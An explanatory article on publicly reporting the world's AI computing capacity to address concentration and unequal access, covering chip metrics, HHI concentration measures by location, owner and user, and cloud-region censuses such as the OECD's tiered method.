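# Public reporting of the world's AI computing capacity as a remedy for concentration and unequal access

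## What is AI compute, and why publish who has it?

AI compute is the capacity of specialised computer chips, and the data centres that house them, to train and run artificial intelligence models. Five companies own most of it, and most of it is in the United States. No official body publishes a worldwide account of who has how much, and the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, found in 2023 that no country had adequate data even on its own AI compute. Compute reporting would fill that gap by having operators regularly disclose their AI compute to a public body, which would publish some or all of it. Proponents hope that governments and donors could then see who lacks compute and direct help to them.

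### Chips, data centres and rental

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running a model. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are leading examples. The five biggest designers had delivered about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of AI hardware, titled *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia's 2022 flagship, the H100, cost about $34,000 at launch. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

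Leading AI projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips working together, which requires an unusual kind of building. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly uses 10 kilowatts. Air cannot remove that much heat from an AI rack, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will need about as much electricity as Seattle and cost $32 billion in construction and computing equipment.

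Few organisations can pay for that, so most rent. A cloud company owns the machines and sells time on them over the internet. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, buyers get exclusive use of new hardware but must finance, maintain and frequently replace it, while renters can start cheaply and expand at will but risk high bills and dependence on one provider. Some of the world's largest users also rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), although OpenAI may have used more compute at the end of 2025 than any other AI developer.

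AI chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over large amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model each time someone asks it a question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular model gives billions of answers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged that inference used most AI compute, relying largely on company estimates from around 2021. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. The distinction matters for access because a hospital that wants to run an existing model may need a few dozen chips, while a university that wants to reproduce a leading model's training needs many thousands.

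### Operations per second and H100-equivalents

The basic measure of a chip's speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications it can perform each second. The size of a training run is measured by its total number of operations. Epoch AI gives the example of a 2024 iPad Pro, which performs about 38 trillion operations per second. Training xAI's model Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion operations, so the tablet would need some 400,000 years to do the same work. The cluster that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably had 25,000 chips and a combined speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The estimate for Stargate Abilene is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than 250 times as much.

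Because chips differ so widely in speed, a bare count of them means little. Analysts therefore convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), by weighting each type of chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100 and adding up:

H100e = sum over chip types of (number of chips × peak speed of that type ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Epoch AI defines a chip's peak speed as its highest rating for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. On that basis, You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, count about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100. Their central estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 therefore equals about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents.

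Peak speed leaves out a chip's memory and how fast chips exchange data, both of which matter a great deal in inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running index of the group's findings, reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A country with older chips may therefore be further behind in what it can offer its users than in its total H100 equivalents (H100e).

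### Concentration and inequity

Compute reporting is meant to help with two problems, over-concentration and inequity. Over-concentration means that a few firms or states hold enough compute to set terms for others. Inequity means that researchers, firms and governments elsewhere cannot get the compute they need. Writers often conflate the two. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, uses "compute divide" to mean both the concentration of training capacity and the scarcity outside it.

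Concentration and unequal access can each exist without the other. Suppose one company owned all the AI compute in ten countries, but the law required it to rent to every customer at cost and public grants covered anyone who could not pay. Every laboratory would get what it needed, but all of them would depend on one supplier, which could change its terms as soon as the law lapsed. If the same chips were instead divided equally among a hundred competing firms, ten in each country, and there were no grants, no firm or state could dictate anything, but a university whose annual budget covers only a week of rental would still go without. Breaking up large owners would not help that university. Giving it credits to spend at a dominant cloud company would help it but could also entrench the company, as Sastry and colleagues point out.

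Both problems occur in practice. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its work on customs records, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A United Nations panel has also published country shares. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how such a lead sustains itself: compute makes better models possible, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. The World Bank says AI start-ups have little choice but to rent compute from large companies that sell rival AI products, though it also notes that there is no consensus on whether the market is too concentrated.

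Data on who owns AI chips do not show who can use them. Google's chips, for example, serve its laboratory Google DeepMind, other internal services and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI. Evidence of unmet need has to come from other sources, and it is weaker. According to the World Bank, low- and middle-income countries other than China have 65% of the world's people and 1% of the capacity of its 500 leading supercomputers. This is a rough proxy for access to AI compute because the list covers supercomputers in general, and the Bank calls its findings indicative. Some researchers in wealthy countries also lack compute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that academic groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their most advanced systems.

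### From a count to a remedy

The case for compute reporting depends on five steps: collecting data on who has compute, publishing it, finding gaps in access, intervening, and measuring again. Each step rests on an assumption that could fail.

Collecting data on AI compute assumes that its holders can and will report it in units that can be added together. The World Bank gives four reasons why country data are scarce: companies guard the details as trade secrets, there is no standard way to measure compute, governments treat it as a matter of national security, and the technology is so new that tracking is still immature. A reporting law could set a standard and override commercial secrecy at home, but it could not compel a foreign government that regards its compute as strategic. Outside groups already track some of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that its open database of data centres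 covers 46% of deployed AI compute worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Publishing the figures, rather than sharing them with a regulator alone, is justified only if the added benefit outweighs any harm. A university in a country without a regulator, for example, could use the figures only if they were published. But Sastry and colleagues warn that such detailed information would attract commercial and state spies.

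To find the gaps, we need to know how much compute people need as well as how much they have. The OECD's *Measuring compute capacity* reports that many governments know neither, and argues that measurement would let them invest more sensibly. But there is no standard amount of compute that a country should have. In the OECD's example, Thailand and Indonesia have placed small clusters in many universities to widen access. Their totals look negligible next to a leading AI company's, but may still be adequate for teaching students. A country may also have little compute at home because it chose to rent it abroad.

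Intervention requires someone with the money or authority to act, and it helps only where users lack compute. South Korea has given start-ups vouchers worth up to $33,000 for cloud computing. The World Bank finds that such schemes are expensive to scale up, tend to favour well-established start-ups and prestigious universities, and do not relieve the underlying scarcity. A lack of skill can also be a bigger obstacle than a lack of compute. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national control over AI, notes that hospitals, municipalities and small firms may lack the expertise to use shared compute. Over-concentration requires different tools, mainly merger control and rules against cloud companies favouring their own AI products. Competition authorities can often demand the figures they need without publishing them, so the case for publication is weaker for addressing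 concentration.

Measuring again assumes that the new figures would show whether the help had worked. A country's share of the world's compute is a poor guide because the total grows so fast. In a year when the world's compute grew 2.6-fold, a country that doubled its own stock would have lost nearly a quarter of its share. A growing stock can also mislead if the machines sit idle. *Who Can Change Course?* therefore asks shared facilities to publish how much of their capacity is in use, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would tie continued funding to periodic reports on outcomes. Both are still proposals, and *Who Can Change Course?* labels its own a hypothesis.

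### Why compute is easier to count than data or skill

AI development also needs data, algorithms (the procedures by which a model learns) and talented people. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, compared compute with these other inputs on four properties. In their judgement, compute rates high on all four.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply chain |
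|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Compute is detectable because it is bulky and uses a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the chillers at a large site are visible in satellite images. Compute is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at the same time, whereas any number of people can hold copies of one dataset. "A share of the world's compute" therefore has a clear meaning, because the shares add up to 100%.

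Compute can be measured because chips have published specifications and an inspector can count them. Skill has no similar measure, since indicators such as citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers. The supply chain for chips is also very concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A public body with the delivery records of a few firms could therefore trace most new chips without questioning every owner, and Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry along these lines. This concentration also limits supply and, in the World Bank's view, helps keep chips out of reach of many developing countries.

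Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify. That is truer of a single chip that an inspector can examine than of the world's stock. Companies do not disclose exact sales for most chip types and periods, as You and colleagues acknowledge, so outsiders have to infer them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch AI notes that these figures exclude chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Satellite images are also of limited use, because most large data centres house mainly general-purpose machines and a picture of the roof does not show which chips are inside.

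### Public figures and confidential reports

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for compute in governing AI. Visibility means knowing who develops and uses AI systems, and how. Allocation means steering AI by changing who gets compute, and enforcement means preventing or responding to rule violations, for instance by cutting off an offender's access. Public reporting aimed at fairness combines visibility with a form of allocation they call positive redistribution, which means making sure that particular countries have access. Large new sites take years to build and need power and expertise that many poorer countries lack, so Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving part of the existing capacity for the Global South at subsidised prices in the meantime.

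Much of what they say about visibility serves a different purpose, helping governments watch for dangerous systems or check compliance with treaties. Reports for that purpose can stay confidential. A US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required companies to tell the government the location and computing power of their largest clusters. Arms control can require even less disclosure. Nuclear inspectors have methods to confirm that a warhead has the properties its owner claims without learning anything else about it.

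Reporting for fairness can do without much of this detail. National totals and the shares of large owners would provide much of what it needs, without addresses or descriptions of individual training runs. But it has to include smaller holdings. The US order covered clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, about thirteen times the estimated speed of the one that trained GPT-4, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute out of governance altogether to protect privacy. A register with those limits would omit a university with forty chips, and would not distinguish a country with a modest, well-used stock from a country with none.

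## Should compute be counted by place, owner or user?

Any national total depends on a rule for assigning chips to countries. Suppose a US company puts chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a start-up in Indonesia. The chips count as Malaysian by location, American by owner and Indonesian by user. The best basis depends on the policy question.

### Jurisdiction, leverage and access

Counting compute by location shows whose territory, and so usually whose law, a data centre falls under. International law lets a state regulate conduct within its borders, as Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* Location also affects latency, the delay before a distant machine responds. A New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald in 2025 describes Qhala, a Kenyan start-up that rents chips outside Africa to build a language model for African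 languages. Its employees cram their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster. A local data centre can also help an organisation comply with rules that keep data in the country. But a cloud company's presence in a country does not show how many AI chips it offers there or at what price, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*.

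The owner basis is better for questions about market power and foreign leverage. An owner sets prices and chooses customers, and its home government can give it orders. States claim authority over their companies' activities abroad, and both the United States and China have laws that compel their firms to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues reviewed 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their investment value, and 56% of the value of projects with a reported AI use. The US share may be higher, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, or lower, because they had little information on China, where US companies probably run less. They add that a legal claim over a data centre does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement and the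 company's cooperation.

Ownership is often shared. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, not the customer, and notes that developers or outside investors may own part of what it attributes to an AI company, as with some of xAI's data centres. Richardson and colleagues instead recorded the operator, the company that runs the site or provides the cloud service. The operator may have more leverage than the investor, because it can cut a customer off. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) likewise defines sovereignty in terms of operational control, which is the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them.

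Counting by user comes closest to measuring access. It would credit the chips Qhala rents to Kenya, which counting by place or owner would not. But it is not always clear who the user is. When a student in Lagos asks ChatGPT a question, OpenAI rents the chips and the student gets the answer. Counting the student as the user shows who benefits from finished AI services. A ministry that wants its universities to do AI research needs to know who can build and change models, which means counting OpenAI instead. Neither count shows unmet need, since low use can mean that people cannot afford compute or that they have little use for it.

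### An invented world of three countries

Imagine a world with 1,000 units of AI compute and three countries.

| | Units on its territory | Units its firms own | Units its users run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 600 | 930 | 700 |
| Country B | 300 | 50 | 200 |
| Country C | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| **HHI** | **4,600** | **8,678** | **5,400** |

The last row is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which US competition authorities use to judge mergers. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* defines it as the sum of the squared market shares, so that one firm with the whole market scores 10,000. The same sum works for countries:

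- Location: 60² + 30² + 10² = 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600
- Owner: 93² + 5² + 2² = 8,649 + 25 + 4 = 8,678
- User: 70² + 20² + 10² = 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400

Squaring the shares gives large holders extra weight. The index is easier to interpret when converted to the number of equal-sized parties that would produce it, which is 10,000 divided by the index. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses this conversion to compare markets across the AI supply chain. In the invented world, the equivalent number of equal-sized countries is 2.2 for hosting, 1.9 for use and 1.2 for ownership.

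The Department of Justice calls a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. That threshold doesn't help here, because even three countries with equal shares would score 3,333.

A minister in C would learn from the first column that C's laws reach 100 units, a tenth of the world's compute. The second column is more worrying because C's firms own only 20 units, so foreigners must own at least 80 of the 100 in C. The owner HHI of 8,678 means that C has almost no alternative suppliers outside A, and if A's government restricted its firms' foreign business, C could lose most of its compute. The third column is more reassuring because C's users run as many units as C hosts, though these may not be the same units. C's users could be renting chips in A while the chips in C serve customers from A, in which case C's researchers would still suffer long delays. The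 minister could find out only from records that give the location, owner and user of each group of chips together, not from three separate national totals.

The choice of basis can also make a policy look like a success or a failure. Suppose the minister subsidises a data centre in C with 100 new units. A firm from A owns it and rents all of its capacity to customers from A. C's share of hosting rises from 10% to 18%, and the location HHI falls from 4,600 to 4,050, but the owner HHI rises to 8,792 and the user HHI to 5,702. A government that published only the location HHI could announce that compute had become more evenly spread, although its own researchers had gained nothing.

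Counting by owner requires a further choice between counting firms, as a competition authority would want, and counting their home countries, as a foreign ministry would want. If thirty competing firms in A each owned 31 units, and B and C had one firm each, the HHI by firm would be only 317. Users in C could shop around for a good price, but one government would still have authority over all thirty firms. Akimitsu finds a similar gap among the developers of leading AI models. In 2025 the HHI by developer was around 490, while the HHI by country was above 4,000 because Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68.

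### Three levels of compute sovereignty

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) makes this kind of comparison with real data centres. It divides compute sovereignty, a country's control over the AI compute it relies on, into three levels: the amount of AI compute on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The first two match the location and owner bases. The third concerns dependence on chip suppliers, and no level covers users.

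Their sample was nine public cloud companies with about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and the smaller European firms Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. As in their earlier census, they checked the companies' customer websites to see where each one offered AI chips at the end of 2024. They counted cloud regions, each a cluster of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, and that these regions were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had chips suitable only for inference.

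| Level | Where the 132 regions fall | Countries that have their own |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | EU 27, United States 26, China 22, elsewhere 57 | 33 |
| Cloud provider | US firms 87, Chinese firms 39, European firms 6 | United States, China and a handful in Europe |
| Chip vendor | Mostly Nvidia | United States and China |

At the first level, territory, AI compute looks fairly widespread outside the poorer continents. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Compute is much more concentrated at the second level, the provider's nationality. According to the NZ Herald, US companies ran 63 of their 87 regions abroad. Chinese companies ran 19 abroad. The territorial Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is about 1,080 if the EU is treated as one party and the other 57 regions are left out of the sum of squares, as Akimitsu does with small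 participants. Including those regions would raise it somewhat. By provider nationality, with Europe again as one party, the index is about 5,240.

On the third level, nearly everyone depends on the United States. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the study, puts US chipmakers' share of AI chips at over 95%. Even the Chinese companies used Nvidia chips in all but three of their 19 regions abroad. This dependence matters when a country wants to expand or replace its hardware. A few months after Kenya's president attended a state dinner in Washington in 2024, the United States left Kenya off a list of countries with open access to advanced chips. Owning a data centre would not have protected Kenya from that decision. National AI projects have not removed the dependence either. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), a Washington think tank's index of more than 170 such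 projects, finds that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

The sample partly determines the second-level result. All nine companies come from the United States, China or Europe, so no country elsewhere could have qualified, however strong its cloud industry. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers outside the census may matter in their home markets. The census also covers only compute that the public can rent, so it omits Meta, which owns a great deal of AI compute but has no cloud division.

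The census counts regions rather than compute, which is a larger problem for measuring inequality. A region with a few dozen old chips counts as much as one with 100,000 new ones. Others have overlooked this when repeating the results. Deloitte, for example, reports the study as finding that US and Chinese companies manage 90% of all AI compute, although the study counted regions at nine companies. The reported number of countries also varies. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives 32, while ITPro gives 33 and Deloitte 34.

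Hawkins and colleagues argue that the right choice among the three levels depends on a government's aims, and that each involves a trade-off. For example, attracting foreign data centres makes a country's supply of compute more secure but uses local electricity, water and land. Some laws use two levels at once. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty, each with its own requirements for European ownership and for location. A register would need to record both ownership and location to show whether a data centre met those requirements.

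### Chips, megawatts, money or hours?

Whichever basis a government chooses, it also needs a unit, and the common ones all leave something out.

| Unit | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Stock of hardware | Speed and memory of each chip, idle time |
| Peak FLOP/s | Maximum arithmetic speed | Numerical precision used, memory, networking, idle time |
| H100e | Peak speed on a common scale | Memory, networking, idle time |
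| Megawatts | Electricity supply | Efficiency of the chips, power for other equipment |
| Money spent | Investment or revenue | Local prices, type of hardware, projects not yet built |
| Chip-hours for rent | Machine time on sale | Type of chip, number available at once, extra charges |

Counting machines tends to overstate the share of computing capacity in countries whose machines are small or old. According to the World Bank, high-income countries host 86% of the world's 500 leading supercomputers but 97% of their capacity. The average machine in a high-income country therefore has about five times the capacity of the average machine elsewhere.

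Peak FLOP/s accounts for chip speed but depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster but less accurately with fewer bits, so a country could double its apparent compute by changing the precision it reports. Prabhakar and colleagues list Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer with 6,128 of Nvidia's H200 chips, at 6.22 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The H200 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same machine could appear in another table at over 12 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

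H100-equivalents (H100e) avoid that problem by fixing the precision at 8 bits. For a chip with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. Such a chip would count as half an H100e even if it matched the H100 in 16-bit work, which understates the capacity of a laboratory that works in 16 bits. The unit also leaves out memory. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and so counts as one H100e, although it has about three-quarters more memory and can run larger models.

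A total in H100 equivalents doesn't show how well the chips are connected. Ten thousand chips add up to the same total whether they are in one building or spread over a hundred universities. In one building, with fast links between them, they can train a large model together. Spread out, they cannot do so efficiently, but they may serve far more students.

Idle time can matter just as much. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models how AI contributes to national power, assumes that chips deliver 80% of their capacity in training and 40% in inference. On those assumptions, a country with 1,000 H100e would get 800 H100e of work from them if it used them entirely for training, and 400 if it used them entirely for inference. The paper makes a further deduction because memory speeds have not kept up with arithmetic speeds, a gap it suggests could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. Because these figures are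 assumptions, they are better for showing how much idle time could matter than for correcting a country's total.

Megawatts are an attractive measure because outsiders can often find out a site's power supply, but a report has to specify whether it means power for the chips or for the whole site. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. If two countries have equal compute but one reports chip power and the other reports site power, the second will seem to have about twice as much. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so even if every country reports the same kind of power, the figures will understate the lead of countries with the latest hardware.

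Sometimes only financial figures are available. Richardson and colleagues used investment value because most projects did not publish their number of chips, but they warn that this ignores bulk discounts and differences in construction and shipping costs between countries. Akimitsu uses revenue to calculate an HHI of 1,410 for cloud companies, which would put the market below the 1,800 threshold, but calls the result a proxy because it is not based on installed capacity. Cloud revenue includes ordinary web hosting and storage, and excludes the chips that companies keep for their own AI work.

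Chip-hours available to rent come closest to what an outside user needs. A thousand chips provide 8.76 million chip-hours a year. If their owner keeps 90%, 876,000 remain for everyone else. That is more than the 672,000 a university would need to use 1,000 chips for four weeks, but if only 100 chips are free at any moment, the work will take at least 40 weeks. The price per hour can also mislead, because cloud companies charge separately for storage and network use, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes.

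A reporting system could avoid much of this trouble by collecting the number of chips of each model at each site. Anyone could then use the manufacturers' specifications to calculate peak speed at any precision, H100 equivalents, total memory and approximate chip power, and could revise the results if a better unit were developed. Networking, idle time and hours available for rent would still need separate questions.

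### Shares per person and per researcher

Larger countries tend to use more compute, so comparing them fairly often means dividing each country's compute by a measure such as population. The choice of divisor can reverse the ranking. In the invented world, A's users run the most compute and C's the least. Suppose A has 350 million people, B has 200 million and C has 10 million, and C has trained unusually many AI researchers for its size.

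| | Units in use | Units per million people | AI researchers | Units per 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 700 | 2 | 70,000 | 10 |
| Country B | 200 | 1 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Country C | 100 | 10 | 20,000 | 5 |

C has the least compute in total and per researcher, but the most per person. A donor that looked at compute per person would help B, while one that wanted to support research would look at compute per researcher and help C. Dividing by population makes more sense for services that anyone might use, such as a medical chatbot, and dividing by the number of researchers makes more sense for grants of computing time.

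Dividing by population can also show how large a gap is. The World Bank reports that the United States had half of the world's secure internet servers in 2024, while low- and middle-income countries together had 9%. Per person, the United States had 200 times as many as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. These are ordinary servers, not AI chips, so the ratios for AI compute may be quite different.

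Per-person figures should divide compute by the number of people it serves. US and Chinese companies are building data centres in Singapore and Malaysia to serve customers across Asia. Dividing those chips by the local population would overstate how much compute serves Singaporeans and Malaysians, since most of it serves people elsewhere. For the same reason, compute per researcher should count the chips that researchers can use, including any they rent abroad.

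Compute per researcher is also a flawed measure, because researchers move to where the compute is. Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told the New York Times that his best students often move to the United States or Europe because GPUs are available there. If half of C's researchers left for the same reason, its compute per researcher would double and equal A's.

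## What do cloud companies' public listings reveal?

Cloud companies publish which machines they rent out and where, because customers have to pick a location before renting one. Researchers can therefore map the AI compute on the open market without asking anyone for data, and the OECD has adopted a method for doing so. The method assigns compute to countries by where the machines are located. It shows which kinds of chip are on offer in each country, but not how many.

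### Counting cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first worldwide count of this kind. They worked in five steps:

1. They chose six providers that together held most of the world's public cloud market: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent.
2. They listed every cloud region on the providers' websites and customer interfaces in October 2023, and found 187 regions in 39 countries.
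3. They recorded which of five Nvidia GPUs each region offered: the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020, the newer H100, and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed for China to get around US export controls. No region offered the last two.
4. They graded the chips. They took the A100 and H100 as suitable for training, and the V100 as too slow for training but adequate for inference.
5. They added up the regions in each country and classed the country by the best chip on offer there.

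Brazil, for example, had five regions. Only one offered GPUs, which were V100s, so Brazil counted as a country with compute for inference only. Japan had nine regions, three of which offered A100s. It counted as a country with compute for training, which required only one region with A100s.

| Class | Best chip for rent | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
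| Compute South | V100 | 13: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
| Compute Desert | None | Everywhere else |

The names play on the Global North and Global South, and the groups largely match. By the researchers' count, India was the only Global South country in the Compute North, and Switzerland was the only Global North country in the Compute South. The Compute Desert was more mixed, with the world's poorest countries alongside nine countries that had cloud regions without GPUs, including Belgium, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Lehdonvirta and colleagues expect the rich countries in this group to cope better, since they can build state-owned compute or put diplomatic pressure on countries that host compute.

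The size of the American lead depended on how good a chip had to be to count.

| | All regions | Regions with GPUs | Regions with A100s | Regions with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 (14%) | 22 (22%) | 18 (38%) | 8 (89%) |
| China | 36 (19%) | 27 (27%) | 9 (19%) | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 124 (66%) | 52 (51%) | 21 (44%) | 1 (11%) |
| **Total** | **187** | **101** | **48** | **9** |

China had the most cloud regions offering GPUs of any kind, but all the regions offering H100s were in the United States, except one in the Netherlands. Someone could therefore make compute look fairly widespread by counting all GPUs alike, or concentrated by counting only the newest, so a published table needs to list several grades of chip separately.

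### Why the newest chips were in so few places

Export controls explain China's lack of H100s, but not why Brazil and Indonesia had only V100s. To find out, Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed five researchers, three employees of large cloud companies and two policy specialists. They found the interviewees through their own professional networks, so the answers are informed guesses that don't test any explanation.

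One possible explanation for the gap between American regions and others was slow distribution. Nvidia is an American company with its strongest sales network at home, so new chips might reach American regions first and other countries later, in which case the gap would shrink without any help. The other possible explanation was economies of scale. Few customers train large models, and those who do can usually send the work to a distant region without losing much performance, so a cloud company does better to build a few very large sites than many medium-sized ones. It builds them in the United States because the first big customers were American, and that concentration could last indefinitely.

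Inference benefits more than training from being close to users, because delays irritate them and moving data over long distances costs money. The interviewees thought this was why older chips were spread more evenly than new ones. Some also expected European customers whose data could not leave Europe to create demand for training compute there.

If the scale explanation is right, a country's class is a better guide to its legal powers than to its researchers' access. A Chilean laboratory could rent A100s in Virginia if it could pay for them, but Chile's government could not require an audit before the training run started, as it could if the chips were in Santiago. The researchers designed their classes with legal powers in mind, so a donor could not rely on them to find underserved universities.

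### The OECD's version

In October 2025 the OECD published Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues' *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, a working paper by the same three researchers and two others. The paper turned the census into a method for regular use. According to OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*, it added OVHcloud, Hetzner and Exoscale, bringing the number of providers to nine.

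The working paper treats the 2023 census as its pilot and singles out the results for OECD members. They hosted 101 of the 187 regions. The number of regions with GPUs worldwide was also 101, but only 52 of those were in OECD countries. Thirteen members had compute fit for training: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four more, Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey, had compute fit only for running models. The remaining members, more than half of this mostly wealthy group, had no AI compute for rent from the six providers.

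The OECD warns in *The geography of AI compute* against reading such results as a score. A country may sensibly share a facility with its neighbours or build its own supercomputer, and neither would improve its position in the count. The OECD also planned to use the data in the OECD.AI Index, which measures how well countries are carrying out its AI recommendations. It has since published the index, but so far only for its own members, which leaves out almost all of the countries with the least compute.

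There is a newer set of country results, from the compute sovereignty study by Hawkins and colleagues, who applied the same method to the nine providers at the end of 2024. Set beside the pilot, their figures suggest fast growth:

| | October 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
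| Countries with chips fit for training | 17 | 24 |
| Regions with AI chips in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips in China | 27 | 22 |
| Regions with AI chips in the EU | 9 | 27 |

The three extra companies account for little of the rise, since they had only six of the 132 regions with AI chips. The original six providers went from 101 such regions to 126. In the EU, they had at least 21, more than twice as many as before.

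Some of the changes are harder to interpret. China lost five regions. In South America, Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one region with V100s in 2023, but by the end of 2024 Brazil was the only country left. Perhaps the cloud companies withdrew ageing chips, or perhaps the researchers counted a different set of chips the second time. Either could make a country's count of regions fall while its rentable compute grew, for example if a company scrapped a few V100s in one city and installed thousands of better chips in another.

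### Automatic queries and four tiers

The OECD now collects the data automatically and shows it on OECD.AI, its AI policy website. A program queries each provider's API, an interface through which software can request information. Some providers require an account, but the program retrieves only information that an ordinary customer could see. It gets a list of the packages of processors, memory and sometimes GPUs that the company rents out, and records which GPU, if any, each package includes.

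The OECD does this for every availability zone, a subdivision of a cloud region that contains one or more data centres. A region with three zones now counts three times, which gives some extra weight to larger sites. The OECD then puts each chip in one of four tiers. The top two tiers include fine-tuning, which means adapting a finished model to a new task with a small amount of further training.

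| Tier | Suitable for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A40, A100, H100 and B300; Amazon Trainium2; Google TPU v7 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference | Nvidia T4; Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia Tesla P100 and M60 |

OECD.AI puts each zone in the tier of its best chip, however many worse ones it has. Zones without GPUs form a fifth group. OECD.AI then gives the share of each country's zones in each tier and the number of zones that offer each chip model.

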